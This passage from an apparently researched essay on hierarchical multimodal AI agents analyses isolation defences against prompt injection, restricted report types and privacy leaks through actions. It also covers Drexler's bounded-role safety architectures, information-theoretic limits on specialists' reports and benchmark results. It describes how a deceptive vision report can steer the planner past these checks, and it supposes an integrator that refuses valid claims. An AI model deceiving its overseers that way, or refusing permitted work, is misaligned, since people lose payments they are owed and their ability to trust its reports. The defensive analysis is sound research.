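On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the small vision model UI-TARS solved 24.4 percent of the tasks without isolation. It reached 29.0 percent as the vision model in the isolated system, which had a separate planner and three attempts per task. Both figures include 30 tasks that the benchmark cannot grade automatically and that were counted as solved. Counted the same way, the isolated system would have scored about 22 percent with a single attempt. Isolation lowered the performance of the larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, much more. Of 109 tasks it had solved without isolation, the isolated version solved 28.4 percent on the first attempt and 56.9 percent at least once in five attempts. The five-attempt figure is an upper bound, since a working system would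 also need a way to recognize which attempt had succeeded.

The same experiments also tested swapping the vision model. The isolated system solved between 65.0 and 68.3 percent of 60 tasks within five attempts with each of three very different vision models. Foerster and colleagues conclude that the planner matters most. However, the weakest of the three vision models had already solved all 60 tasks on its own, so harder tasks might have shown larger differences between the models.

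Isolation fixes which actions the program contains, but which of them it carries out still depends on the reports. If the vision model wrongly reports that the other driver's signal was red, the insurer's program will follow the payment branch as written. Foerster and colleagues checked reports against a second vision model and against the web page's underlying code, and found neither check reliable against deliberate deception.

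### Fixed values and free text

A compromise is to let the planner read reports but restrict what they can contain. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the quarantined model pass only four kinds of value to the privileged one: whole numbers, decimals, true or false, and a choice from a list the designer has approved. Even if the quarantined model reads a malicious instruction, it cannot pass the instruction on, because a number cannot express a command and the designer has checked every word on the list.

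In Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent, the quarantined model reads each customer review and returns two whole numbers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The agent can then compare products without reading the reviews itself. They report that all attacks stopped succeeding across three test applications (shopping, scheduling and fixing software bugs).

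A field limited to a fixed list of n values carries at most log₂ n bits. The color of the signal, with its four possible answers, carries at most 2 bits, whereas a free-text paragraph of 500 letters and spaces can carry more than 2,000. Twenty fields with four possible answers each can together carry up to 40 bits. That is one reason to cap the number of values in a report, and Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists.

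Newer systems use the same idea. The agent in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) can ask an isolated model about hidden parts of a web page, and receives an answer only if it fits a type declared beforehand. In a stricter example from *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, a model reads a bug report that anyone could have written and answers one question with "yes", "no" or "unclear". The software converts every other reply, and every failure, to "unclear".

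Jacob and colleagues' guarantee does not cover misleading values. A review can still get an undeserved 10, and a video agent can still choose "red" when the answer is green. A fixed list also leaves out anything its designer did not expect. The remark that the gray car "went straight through" would be lost unless it fit one of the permitted answers. A sensible compromise for the insurer might be to use fixed values for the facts that can trigger a payment and send free text only to a human reader.

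### What the reports keep private

The same restrictions can protect the people in the recordings. A report on the dash-cam video can give the color of the signal but omit the faces of pedestrians, the license plates of parked cars and the conversation inside the vehicle. The integrator then cannot disclose these details, because it never receives them. Hyland and colleagues call this data minimization by design, since each agent gets only the data its task requires. Foerster and colleagues also suggest running an open vision model on the user's own machine while a commercial model does the planning elsewhere. They present this as a benefit of their design but did not test it.

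The specialist still processes the whole recording. If an outside company runs the audio agent, that company receives the caller's voice even though the integrator gets only a report. The privacy gain depends on where each specialist runs and what it stores.

Reports can also be sensitive in their own right. A transcript of the emergency call may contain a name, an address and a description of an injury, and it is easier to search and copy than the recording. Limiting reports to fixed values helps less here than it does against prompt injection, because even a yes-or-no answer about whether the caller had been drinking could be the most damaging fact in the file. The integrator also receives all the reports, which together may identify someone even if no single report would.

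Information can also escape through what a system does with a value. Suppose the software requests medical records only when the audio agent reports an injury. Anyone who sees the request learns about the injury without seeing the report. Garby and colleagues describe such gaps in CaMeL's tracking of private data, including cases where the absence of an action reveals the private value. They also discuss FIDES, a related system with an optional rule that lets through values that have only a few possibilities, because each can reveal only a little. They object that nobody can tell from a given run whether such a value was a harmless release or a real leak.

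### Bounded roles and the agent at the top

Some researchers see separation as a route to safer AI in general. Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, contrasts two pictures of advanced AI. In the first, a single powerful agent forms goals, plans in private and acts. In the second, his open agency model, generative models propose many plans and other models criticize them. People use the criticisms to choose a plan, and task-specific agents carry it out in small steps under a budget. Independent monitors guide the plan's revision. Elsewhere he calls this kind of arrangement a role architecture.

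Drexler argues that no single part has to be perfectly trustworthy. Critics can reject a bad proposal, a budget limits what a bad step can do, and people can change the goal by changing the prompt. He thinks methods that make AI systems "usually do approximately what humans intend" could be good enough inside such a structure, whereas a dominant single agent might leave people only one chance to set its goals. A very capable model could fill any of the roles, because they divide the work without limiting how capable each part can be. He also accepts that a single agent may be better for narrow tasks that need fast decisions, such as driving.

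The hierarchy of specialists has only some of these features. It divides the work by kind of input, while Drexler divides it by stage of decision. An integrator that reads the reports, forms the plan, judges it and pays the claim still combines most of the roles he wants to separate. To get the protection he describes, the insurer would need another agent or a person to review the proposed decision, and a separate component with a spending limit to make the payment.

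Hyland and colleagues go further than Drexler and recommend deliberately restricting each agent's abilities, information, tools and resources, even if that somewhat reduces general capability. In one of their examples, no single agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted web content and unrestricted communication with the outside world. They support their position and proposed research program with analogies to firms, markets and multicellular organisms, but report no experiment comparing a bounded system with a single large model.

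The agent at the top could regain everything the others have given up. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that an orchestrator with unrestricted information and authority would recreate the single large model one level higher. This can happen even when the orchestrator never receives raw input. The insurer's integrator receives reports containing private facts from the emergency call and untrusted wording from the claimant's files. If it can also send emails, it has the combination that Hyland and colleagues warn against. They recommend giving orchestrators narrow mandates and transparent rules for allocating tasks, having several of them check one another, and passing critical decisions to people.

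They also acknowledge that a system of simple agents may be harder to predict than one model. They respond that supervisors can observe and restrict the messages between agents, whereas a large model's internal workings are hard to interpret. That is a reason to expect better supervision, but it does not show that a system of safe agents is itself safe. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that it need not be, for one kind of safety. But in the same setting, they restored the guarantee with a rule about messages between agents, which supports the idea that designers should focus on the interfaces.

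In the dialogue *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan argues that AI safety lacks a good mathematical theory of agents made up of other agents. A reader's comment put the objection to the top agent more bluntly, asking if the key question isn't still whether the agents at the top are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals people intend. Jan replied that by the "top" layer he means the whole that the parts make up, which need not be more powerful than its parts. A university's tea appreciation society, for instance, has some agency of its own, but not much.

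That answers the question for a society or a crowd of equals, but less fully for the insurer, whose integrator is one part of the system and makes the decisions. If the integrator tends to refuse valid claims, neither better specialists nor isolating it from the claimant's files will correct that. Restricting its authority can limit the damage, for example through a rule in the payment software that sends every refusal above a certain amount to a person.

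## What a report leaves out

Isolation protects the integrator by keeping material away from it, but some of that material may matter to the claim. A video agent that reports only the color of the signal leaves out the pedestrians' faces, as the insurer wants, but it also leaves out the gray car's brake lights. Information theory gives an exact measure of what a report can lose, and the theory of distributed detection gives some idea of how much loss is unavoidable.

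### The limit on any report

*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, averaged over all cases. The usual unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Let Y be the fact the decision depends on, here whether the other driver's signal was red or green, and let X be the dash-cam video. If both colors are equally likely beforehand, the uncertainty about Y is 1 bit. Suppose the signal is plainly visible in 80 percent of such videos and glare hides it in the rest, whatever its color. The mutual information between Y and X, written I(Y;X), is then 0.8 bits.

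Now let R be the video agent's report. If the agent makes the report from the video alone, the *data-processing inequality* states that

I(Y;R) ≤ I(Y;X).

No processing of the video can produce more information about the signal than the video contained. The reason is easiest to see by counting the information in two orders. Someone who watches the video first and then reads the report learns I(Y;X) from the video and nothing further from the report. Someone who reads the report first learns I(Y;R), and may then learn more from the video. Both end up with the same material, so the totals must agree:

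I(Y;X) = I(Y;R) + I(Y;X | R).

The last term is how much someone who has read the report could still learn about Y from the video, which is the amount of information about Y that the report leaves out. This term is never negative, which proves the inequality.

Suppose the agent states the color in only three quarters of the videos where the signal is visible, and otherwise doesn't mention the signal. Its reports then carry 0.6 bits. They omit the signal in 40 percent of all files, and in half of those the video shows the color, so the loss is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 bits.

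If the agent always states the color when it can see it, the loss is zero. Statisticians call such a report *sufficient*, an idea Ronald Fisher introduced in 1920. A sufficient report can be short. Twenty seconds of video may fill millions of bytes, but a question with two possible answers has at most 1 bit of uncertainty, and the word "red" can remove all of it. So the amount of detail in the recording is a poor guide to how much the integrator misses.

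A report is sufficient only for a particular question. "The signal was red at second 39" may contain everything the video shows about the signal, but it is useless for estimating the car's speed. This is a weakness of the descriptions that Agent-Omni's master agent writes in the first stage, before anyone has asked about the signal. They will be sufficient for the eventual question only if they are very long or happen to include the right details.

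The inequality also assumes that the report draws only on the video, which is not true in some systems. Orchestra-o1's sub-agents can search the web, so one of them could look up how long the signals at that junction stay red and report a fact that was not in the video. The limit then applies to the video and the web page together.

The data processing inequality also assumes a reader who can extract everything the material contains. A text-only model can extract nothing from pixels, and a native multimodal model may overlook a small lamp in a corner of the frame. A specialist that reads the lamp correctly creates no information, but it puts the information in a form the integrator can use. So the inequality does not predict that a hierarchy will answer fewer questions correctly than a native model, and only measurement can show whether it does. But later agents cannot recover from a report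 what it leaves out. The same is true of each summary of a report, so the leader in the society of mind cannot use reasoning to recover a disagreement that the organizer left out.

### Verdicts and strengths of evidence

James March and Herbert Simon described this kind of loss in human organizations in 1958. *Uncertainty absorption*, as they called it, occurs when someone draws inferences from a body of evidence and passes on the inferences instead of the evidence. The video agent does this when it examines six blurred frames and reports "not speeding". The integrator would receive the same two words after a minute of clear footage.

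Human experts sometimes leave out their uncertainty on purpose. According to *Communicating Uncertainty* in Issues in Science and Technology, some feel that stating it explicitly would convey more precision than the evidence warrants. Decision-makers must then guess how strong the evidence is.

Suppose the insurer wants to know whether the other driver was speeding, and gives it even odds before looking at the file. The gray car appears in only a few frames, and its movement in them is twice as likely if the driver was within the limit as if he was speeding. The soundtrack contains a long screech of tires, which is ten times as likely if he was speeding as if he was not. Both figures are *likelihood ratios*, the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

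If both specialists report bare verdicts, the integrator has one vote for speeding and one against. Unless it knows more about the specialists, that is a tie. If they report the ratios, it can multiply them with the prior odds of 1:

1 × ½ × 10 = 5.

The odds are now 5:1 that the driver was speeding, a probability of 5/6, or about 83 percent. The recordings are the same in both cases, but the verdicts left out how strong the evidence was, and the answer depends on that.

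The multiplication is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent given the answer. This means that among speeding drivers, the sound does not help predict the picture, and the same is true among drivers who were not speeding. A wet road could break this condition because it affects both tire noise and how the car slows down.

The specialists also need to report ratios rather than their own probabilities. Suppose that only one driver in five speeds at this junction, so the prior odds are 1:4, and each specialist has already included these odds in its estimate. The video agent would report odds of 1:8 and the audio agent 10:4. An integrator that multiplied these would count the prior odds twice and get odds of 0.31, or a probability of 24 percent. Counting them once gives the correct odds, ¼ × 5 = 1.25, or 56 percent.

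None of the reports in the systems described so far has a field for how strongly the evidence favors one answer over another. SeeingEye includes a confidence level with its description of a picture, but Zhang and colleagues define it as confidence that the description is complete and accurate. A translator could report high confidence in its description of the gray car's position in every frame even though those positions favor one answer by only 2:1.

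### What radar engineers worked out

Engineers faced the same problem when they wanted to combine several radar stations. *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications* (Chamberland and Veeravalli, 2007) traces interest in the subject during the 1980s and early 1990s to distributed radar and the high cost of transferring data at the time. Each station processed its own signal and sent a short message, often just a yes or no, to a *fusion center*, which decided whether a target was present. The fusion center corresponds to the integrator and the stations to the specialists.

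Tenney and Sandell (1981), in *Detection with Distributed Sensors*, extended the classical theory of detection to this arrangement, in which the sensors work as a team. Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, then worked out how the fusion center should combine the sensors' decisions. The best rule is a weighted vote. For independent sensors, the weight of a "yes" is

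log (P_D / P_F),

where P_D is the share of real targets that the sensor detects and P_F is the share of cases without a target in which it raises a false alarm. The weight of a "no" is

log ((1 − P_F) / (1 − P_D)).

This rule can break the tie in the speeding example. Suppose that on past claims the video agent reported "speeding" for 70 percent of speeding drivers and 30 percent of other drivers, and that the audio agent's figures were 90 and 10 percent. The audio agent's report of "speeding" then multiplies the odds by 9, and the video agent's report of "not speeding" divides them by about 2.3. The resulting odds are 3.9:1, a probability of 79 percent, which is close to the 83 percent from the full ratios.

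But these weights reflect each specialist's average reliability, and the evidence in a particular file may be much weaker. If traffic noise covers most of the soundtrack, the audio agent might still answer "speeding" on evidence that favors it by only 1.2:1. The weighted vote again gives 79 percent. The correct odds are 1.2 × ½ = 0.6, a probability of 38 percent, so the integrator would be fairly confident in the wrong conclusion.

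Adding a little detail to each message helps a lot, at least in a simple case. *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* (Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias, 1987) calculates how well four identical sensors detect a signal in random noise. Each sensor alone detects 95 percent of signals and has a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The table compares three kinds of message.

| What each sensor sends | False alarms at the fusion center | Signals detected |
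|---|---|---|
| Its decision | 1.4% | 99.95% |
| Its decision and one bit of confidence | 0.13% | 99.98% |
| Its raw measurement | 0.1% | 99.98% |

The extra bit indicated only whether the measurement was within 20 percent of the sensor's threshold, but it removed most of the difference between bare decisions and raw data. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) similarly says that, in general, a fusion center with partial information performs worse than one with all the data, but good processing at the sensors can make the loss small.

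Thomopoulos and colleagues proved that two identical sensors reporting only their decisions cannot give a higher detection rate than one sensor at the same rate of false alarms, and that at least three are needed to do so. With the confidence bit, two sensors did better than one. A system with one vision agent and one audio agent therefore has good reason to include the strength of the evidence in its reports, although the theorem assumes equally reliable sensors and the two agents will rarely be equally reliable.

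Specialists are also harder to replace when they report only a verdict. Viswanathan and Varshney note that the best threshold for one sensor depends on the rules the other sensors use, and that even identical sensors can sometimes do better with different rules. If the insurer installs a new audio agent, it may have to change how much evidence the video agent needs before it answers "speeding". If the video agent reported its likelihood ratio instead, it would have no threshold to adjust.

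These results assume that the designer knows how often each kind of evidence occurs under each hypothesis. A radar engineer can derive those frequencies from the physics of the receiver. A language model that writes "10:1" usually has no equally solid basis for the ratio, so the insurer would have to check on past claims whether evidence rated 10:1 is ten times as common among speeding drivers as among other drivers. False reports raise further problems, but an agent that reports honestly can still give a badly scaled ratio.

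A tandem arrangement can also reduce the loss, though the strict design rules it out. One sensor sends its decision to a second, which combines it with its own raw measurement and makes the final decision. Viswanathan and Varshney show that with two sensors, the best tandem arrangement is at least as good as the best one with a separate fusion center, because the second sensor can apply the fusion center's rule and also has its own measurement. For the insurer, this would mean letting the video agent read the audio agent's report and decide the claim. The advantage does not last as more sensors are added, because the probability of missing a target falls much more slowly in a long chain than with a fusion center.

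### Facts that exist only in combination

A specialist can report the exact strength of its evidence and still leave out what matters. Suppose a witness on an emergency call correctly tells the operator that "the car on the left" ran the light, and a photo taken from where the witness stood shows which car was on the left. Suppose also that one of the two cars ran the light, and that before anyone considers the call or the photo, all four combinations of which car was on the left and which ran the light are equally likely.

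| The witness means | The gray car is | The car that ran the light |
|---|---|---|
| The car on the left | On the left | The gray car |
| The car on the left | On the right | The claimant's car |
| The car on the right | On the left | The claimant's car |
| The car on the right | On the right | The gray car |

This is the logical operation called *exclusive-or*. The claimant's car ran the light if exactly one of two things is true: the witness means the car on the left, or the gray car is on the left. Let A be the side the witness names, B the side the gray car is on, and Y the identity of the car that ran the light. The call alone leaves both answers equally likely, and so does the photo, but together they settle the question:

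I(Y;A) = 0, I(Y;B) = 0, I(Y;A,B) = 1 bit.

If the integrator asks each specialist whether the gray car ran the light, the best answer either can give is "as likely as not". Both likelihood ratios are exactly 1:1, so their product is too. Weighting the answers doesn't help, because neither depends on the recording. Yet the audio agent could have reported "the car on the left" and the image agent "the gray car is on the left", and each of those reports also carries just 1 bit. Information is lost because the integrator asks for opinions about Y instead of the observations behind them.

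A blank report from the audio agent would be sufficient for Y by the definition above, because the call alone contains no information about which car ran the light. The insurer could therefore test each specialist separately, find that its reports preserve everything its own recording contains about the question, and still have a system that cannot answer it. To rule this out, sufficiency has to hold for all the recordings together.

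Liang and colleagues distinguish information that is shared between modalities, unique to one of them, or *synergistic*, meaning that it arises only when they are combined. If the crash is both visible and audible, the integrator may lose nothing when one agent leaves it out. If the color of the signal is visible only in the video, the integrator depends on the video agent to report it. The witness's remark is synergistic with the photo, and neither specialist alone can tell that its half is important.

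In the theory of distributed detection, this is the case in which the observations are dependent given the answer. Viswanathan and Varshney report that in this case a sensor's own likelihood ratio is no longer a sound basis for its message, and that finding the best rules is intractable in general. The simplest design, in which each specialist reports one number and the integrator adds them, fails because it would need high totals for two of the four rows in the table and low totals for the other two, but the two pairs of totals always have the same sum.

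Separate video and audio reports of an accident often leave out the order of events. Suppose the video agent reports that the gray car braked, and the audio agent reports that a horn sounded. Both reports are true and neither is vague, but they don't show which happened first. If the car braked first, its driver had probably seen the danger himself, but if the horn came first, he may have been reacting to it.

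The order is clear if the reports give times, such as braking at second 38.6 and the horn at second 39.2. But if both agents round to the nearest second, both report second 39 and the order is lost again. If the horn is on a witness's phone recording instead of the dash-cam's soundtrack, the times come from different clocks, and the integrator needs an event that appears in both recordings, such as the impact, to line them up. A specialist that works on one recording has no particular reason to report the time of the impact to a tenth of a second, so the designer has to ask for it in advance.

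### Asking again

If the reports leave out details such as times, the integrator can ask for them in a follow-up question. The data-processing inequality still applies to all the answers taken together, but each answer can recover part of what the first report lost, and enough good questions could reduce the loss to zero.

Research on distributed detection partly supports the reply. Viswanathan and Varshney describe networks in which the fusion center sends its provisional decision back to the sensors, which then adapt their own decision rules, and they report that this feedback improves performance. The insurer's integrator could similarly tell the video agent that it is about to refuse the claim because the witness blames the claimant's car, and ask whether anything in the footage contradicts the witness. The rules that keep untrusted material out of instructions would limit how much of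 this the integrator could say.

The evidence from SeeingEye is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of outer rounds, which determines how many times the reasoner can ask for more information. They report accuracies of 34.21, 36.84 and 44.62 percent with one, two and three rounds on the vision version of MMMU-Pro, and they take this as strong support for repeated questioning. But their main results give 44.62 percent as the score on the standard version of the benchmark and 33.33 percent on the vision version, so at least one label must be wrong. If all three figures come from the standard version, the ten-point gain is real. If only the last one does, three rounds scored 33.33 percent on the vision version, which is no better than one round. More rounds also give the translator more chances to use its tools, so even a real gain would not be due to the questions alone.

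The integrator can only ask follow-up questions about things it has thought of. It may use general knowledge that junctions have signals to ask about the color when no report mentions a signal. It may also take a hint from a report, such as one saying that glare hides the signal. In SeeingEye's church-poster example, the hint came from the user's question.

Suppose a second voice can be heard faintly on the emergency call, telling the witness what to say. The audio agent transcribes the witness's words accurately and leaves out the second voice, because its instruction was to report what the witness said. The integrator might have asked about the second voice if it had known of it, but nothing in the file indicates that there was one.

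This limit applies however intelligent the integrator is. It chooses its questions from the reports, so two recordings with the same reports lead to the same questions, apart from any random choice. To discover the whisper, it would have to ask about other voices in every call with an ordinary transcript. If one call in 500 has such a voice, the answer removes about 0.02 bits of uncertainty on average, and an agent that chooses the most informative question will always find a more informative one. But mutual information does not measure the stakes, and an answer that is almost always "no" may still be worth having if the rare "yes" would reverse the decision.

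Routine questions can cover the dangers the insurer already knows about, such as other voices, cuts in the video, or a date on the screen that does not match the claim. For everything else, the integrator can ask whether the recording contains anything unusual. The specialist then has to decide what is relevant, but it may not have the claimant's statement or the other specialists' findings. An audio agent without the photo cannot tell that the words "on the left" matter, and might reasonably answer that nothing was unusual.

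The exclusive-or case is difficult for the same reason. When both specialists reply "as likely as not", there seems to be nothing more to learn. The integrator has to suspect that the answer depends on the audio and video in combination, and then ask what the witness said and where the cars were, instead of asking the specialists to try harder.

A native multimodal model could also overlook the whisper, but it has a chance to notice because it receives the sound. An integrator that has only the transcript can't notice the whisper until somebody asks.

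### Narrow and rich reports

The form of the report determines which of these losses can occur. The table compares four forms, from the narrowest to the richest, with the accident as the example.

| Form of report | Example | What the integrator can do with it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Not speeding" | Count it, or weight it by the agent's past reliability | The strength of the evidence in this file |
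| Likelihood ratio | "2:1 against speeding" | Combine it with independent evidence on the same question | Facts that matter only in combination, and evidence on other questions |
| Timed observations | "Gray car brakes at second 38.6" | Put events in order and combine them across recordings | Events that the designer did not list |
| Free description | A paragraph on the whole clip | Notice something nobody expected, and ask about it | Details the specialist missed or thought unimportant |

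A richer form of report can leave out information that a narrower one includes. A paragraph about the clip, for example, may omit when things happened and how strongly the car's movements suggest speeding.

Narrow reports work well for questions the designer can state in advance. The figures for the four sensors suggest that a few levels of strength could be enough for a single well-defined question. Narrow fields also keep out instructions hidden in the claimant's files. But if the form only has fields for the signal, the speed and the time of impact, the audio agent can't report the whisper even if it hears it.

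Detailed reports can include unexpected observations, but they are harder to test and give the integrator more to interpret. A language model reading a long file may give a vivid remark more weight than a likelihood ratio, so extra information could make its decision worse, which would never happen with an ideal reader.

A fixed form could provide some of both if it had a yes-or-no field for whether the recording contains something relevant that the form does not cover. The field adds at most 1 bit to each report, and it cannot carry an instruction. The integrator would not learn about the whisper from a "yes", but it would have a reason to send the call to a person. The audio agent would still have to hear the second voice and recognize that it could matter, so the insurer would have to tell the audio agent more about the claim than Agent-Omni's master is required to.

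## Measured results with and without direct access to inputs

A report can leave out a crucial detail, but how often that changes the answer depends on the questions. The most direct way to measure the effect is to ask one model the same questions, once with the picture and once with only a specialist's report. Be My Eyes and Agent-Omni both allow a comparison close to this.

### The same model with and without the image

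In Be My Eyes, Huang and colleagues compared GPT-4o as a reasoner relying on reports from the small Qwen perceiver with a baseline in which GPT-4o received the image itself. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MMMU, MMMU Pro and two sets of mathematics problems with pictures.

| What answers the question | MMMU | MMMU Pro | MathVista | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the text of the question only | 48.9 | 29.4 | 30.9 | 28.8 |
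| GPT-4o after one report from the perceiver | 64.0 | 48.3 | 67.2 | 31.0 |
| The perceiver, after up to five turns with GPT-4o | 64.6 | 49.9 | 68.3 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4o with the image | 68.3 | 56.7 | 65.6 | 36.4 |

The full system, in the third row, scores 3.6 to 6.8 points below GPT-4o with the image on three of the four tests. The single-report version in the second row, which is closer to the strict design, is 4.3 points behind on MMMU, 8.4 on MMMU Pro and 5.4 on MathVision.

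Replacing the single report with a conversation adds 0.6 to 1.8 points. Huang and colleagues attribute the gain to the exchange of questions and answers. But the change also lets the model that can see give the final answer, so the experiment does not isolate the value of follow-up questions.

Another way to read the table is to ask how much of the benefit of having the image a report can supply. If T is the score from text alone, D the score with direct access and H the score of the hierarchy, that share is

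(H − T) / (D − T).

With a single report, the figure is 78 percent on MMMU, 69 percent on MMMU Pro and 29 percent on MathVision. The MathVision figure is uncertain because the image itself adds only 7.6 points to GPT-4o's score.

On MathVista, the hierarchy scored 68.3, compared with 65.6 for GPT-4o with direct access to the images. The perceiver alone scored 65.1 before its collaboration training and 67.7 afterwards, so working with GPT-4o added only 0.6 points. The result shows that a small specialist can match a large native model in its own field, but it provides little evidence about how well an agent can decide from reports.

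The type of question matters more than these averages suggest. GPT-4o answered nearly half of MMMU without any image, and when general knowledge is enough to answer a question, the score won't show what the report left out. MMMU Pro removes questions that models can answer from the text alone and adds more answer options. On that version, the full system's deficit grows from 3.7 to 6.8 points. On the medical questions, it grows from 4.0 points on MMMU to 8.7 on MMMU Pro (50.4 against 59.1). General knowledge can't supply the color of a signal at a particular junction at second 39, so the larger deficits are probably the better guide for the insurer.

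The perceiver's training data was also biased. Huang and colleagues generated up to eight simulated conversations for each training question and discarded the question if none reached the right answer. They explain that the visual information in these cases was typically too complex or abstract to put into words. They did not filter the test questions this way, so the filter does not directly inflate the scores. But the perceiver was never trained on the pictures that are hardest to describe, and the share of questions discarded would have been a useful estimate of how often the necessary visual information can't be put into words.

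*Agent-Omni* provides a second comparison that uses the same model in both conditions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered image questions directly and served as the master agent with three different image specialists.

| What answers the question | MathVision | MMMU | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude with the image | 45.95 | 70.37 | 59.88 |
| Claude as master, Claude as image specialist | 44.71 | 70.37 | 60.23 |
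| Claude as master, Qwen2.5 Omni as image specialist | 40.67 | 65.88 | 52.95 |
| Claude as master, Phi-4 Multimodal as image specialist | 38.68 | 58.97 | 36.07 |
| Qwen2.5 Omni alone | 32.44 | 57.62 | 37.05 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal alone | 25.52 | 47.93 | 29.42 |

On the image tests, at least, the master seems to depend on the specialist's reports. Replacing Claude with Phi-4 as the image specialist lowers the MMMU-Pro score by 24 points, to far below what Claude scores with direct access to the images. If the master also had access to the images when it decides, a poor specialist should hardly matter.

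When the specialist is as capable as the native model, the loss almost disappears. But the prompt suggests that the specialist receives the user's whole question, in which case it can answer the question in its report and the master only has to repeat the answer. Near parity therefore shows that relaying loses little accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but it doesn't show that the master could have answered from a description of the picture alone.

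With Qwen2.5 Omni as the specialist, Claude scored 4.5 points lower on MMMU than it did with direct access to the images, 6.9 lower on MMMU-Pro and 5.3 lower on MathVision. GPT-4o, working from a single report, scored 4.3, 8.4 and 5.4 points lower on the same benchmarks. The close match is partly luck, since the systems differ in nearly every detail and neither paper gives error margins. Still, both integrators lost roughly four to eight points on exam questions with pictures, each relying on a different, weaker specialist.

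STI-Bench, a set of questions about exact positions and movements in video, is the closest test to the accident claim. Claude alone scored 38.13 percent, and Agent-Omni with Claude as the video specialist scored 40.00 percent. Neither score is close to good enough for deciding who caused a collision, so the low accuracy of both designs matters more here than the difference between them.

### Voices and other sounds

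For the emergency call, the insurer would want to know whether a specialist can pass on cues such as fear in the caller's voice. Agent-Omni, using Qwen2.5 Omni as its audio specialist, beat Qwen2.5 Omni alone on three tests. It scored 73.20 percent against 70.90 on MMAU (a broad test of audio reasoning), 51.97 against 38.35 on recognizing emotion in conversations, and 98.60 against 97.85 on identifying a speaker's gender.

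The master agent, Claude, never heard the voice but scored 13.6 points higher on emotion than the audio model that did. Its score reached 51.97 after the first round and did not change in later rounds, so follow-up questions do not explain the gain. Claude's questions may have been more useful than the benchmark's, or Claude may have interpreted the words of the conversation better.

In the audio results, some of the hierarchy's advantage over weaker native models may also come from having an integrator that follows instructions. Qwen2 Audio, an older model, scored 50.14 percent alone on speaker gender, which is about chance. With Qwen2 Audio as Claude's audio specialist, the system scored 99.50 percent. The model could clearly distinguish the speakers' genders, so when tested alone it presumably failed to answer in the form the test required. Phi-4 scored only 35.41 percent alone on the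 same two-way question, which also suggests unusable answers more than poor audio recognition.

None of this applies to a pipeline that sends the integrator only a transcript. Qwen2.5 Omni could report that the caller sounded frightened because it had the audio and Claude could query it. A transcription program would supply the words "he just went straight through" but not how the caller said them. Claude would have to guess the emotion from the words, and would often have no basis for inferring the speaker's gender. An insurer that wants to use tone of voice needs an audio specialist that reports on it, and should test those reports separately from the transcripts.

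### Small specialists against larger native models

Mokaria and colleagues conclude that, across robotics, screen navigation, media editing and long videos, frameworks that fuse modalities generally outperform those that use language as the intermediate. Delegated perception was the earliest approach, so a survey of the field partly compares older models with newer ones. Zhuge and colleagues' society of mind, an early system that delegated perception, scored 67.42 percent in 2023 on A-OKVQA, a test that combines pictures with general knowledge. Its component models are now too old for the score to be evidence for or against the design.

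More recent developers report the opposite of the survey's conclusion, usually with a stronger reasoner in the hierarchy than in the native model. With DeepSeek-R1 as the reasoner and the same small Qwen perceiver, Be My Eyes beat GPT-4o by 0.5 points on MMMU Pro, 7.1 on MathVista and 12.1 on MathVision. But DeepSeek-R1 scored 42.6 percent on MathVision with no image and no report, 6.2 points more than GPT-4o scored with the image, so about half the lead on that test did not come from perception. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a multimodal version of DeepSeek-R1 would be the proper comparison, but none existed for them to test.

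SeeingEye makes a bolder claim because its two models have only 11 billion parameters in total. Zhang and colleagues compared it with Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a native vision-language model with 32 billion.

| Benchmark | SeeingEye | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 60.78 | 51.56 | 55.00 |
| MMMU-Pro, standard | 44.62 | 32.93 | 38.99 |
| MMMU-Pro, vision | 33.33 | 28.77 | 31.72 |
| OCR-BenchV2 | 33.99 | 33.49 | 33.17 |
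| MIA-Bench | 84.10 | 89.60 | 91.40 |

SeeingEye's large leads are on the tests that demand the most subject knowledge. On OCR-BenchV2, which mostly requires reading text in pictures, the three systems score within a point of one another. SeeingEye is clearly behind on MIA-Bench, which requires following layered instructions about several regions of an image. These results are what one would expect if the reasoner contributes knowledge and the description loses visual detail, although the researchers present them as evidence that separating perception from reasoning works better in general.

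A more serious problem is that baseline scores vary between papers. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored about 23 percent on both versions of MMMU-Pro. Huang and colleagues measured 39.8 percent for the same model on MMMU Pro, which is higher than the 32-billion version's score in SeeingEye's table. Huang and colleagues prompted every model to reason step by step, and a difference in prompts or in how software extracts the answers could account for much of the gap. Whatever the reason, a baseline that can vary by 16 points between two papers cannot support a claim of a 12-point lead.

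SeeingEye's own cost comparison also shows that extra computation could account for a good part of the 9-point lead. When Zhang and colleagues gave the 32-billion model three runs and took the best, it scored 60.67 percent on MMMU, against 60.78 for SeeingEye, a difference equivalent to one question in 900. They chose three runs because SeeingEye can also iterate three times. If "best" means that a question counts as correct when any one of the runs gets it right, the baseline has an unfair advantage, because a working system would not know which run to trust.

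Comparisons between two hierarchies avoid some of these difficulties. Zhang and colleagues adapted OpenManus, an open toolkit for building agents, to use the same 8-billion-parameter text model as SeeingEye, with a Qwen vision model as a tool. The adapted system scored 50.67 percent on MMMU and 18.18 percent on the standard version of MMMU-Pro, 10 and 26 points below SeeingEye. In both systems, a text-only model depends on a vision model's reports. Differences in how the systems exchange information and how well the developers tuned them affected scores more than direct access did for GPT-4o or Claude.

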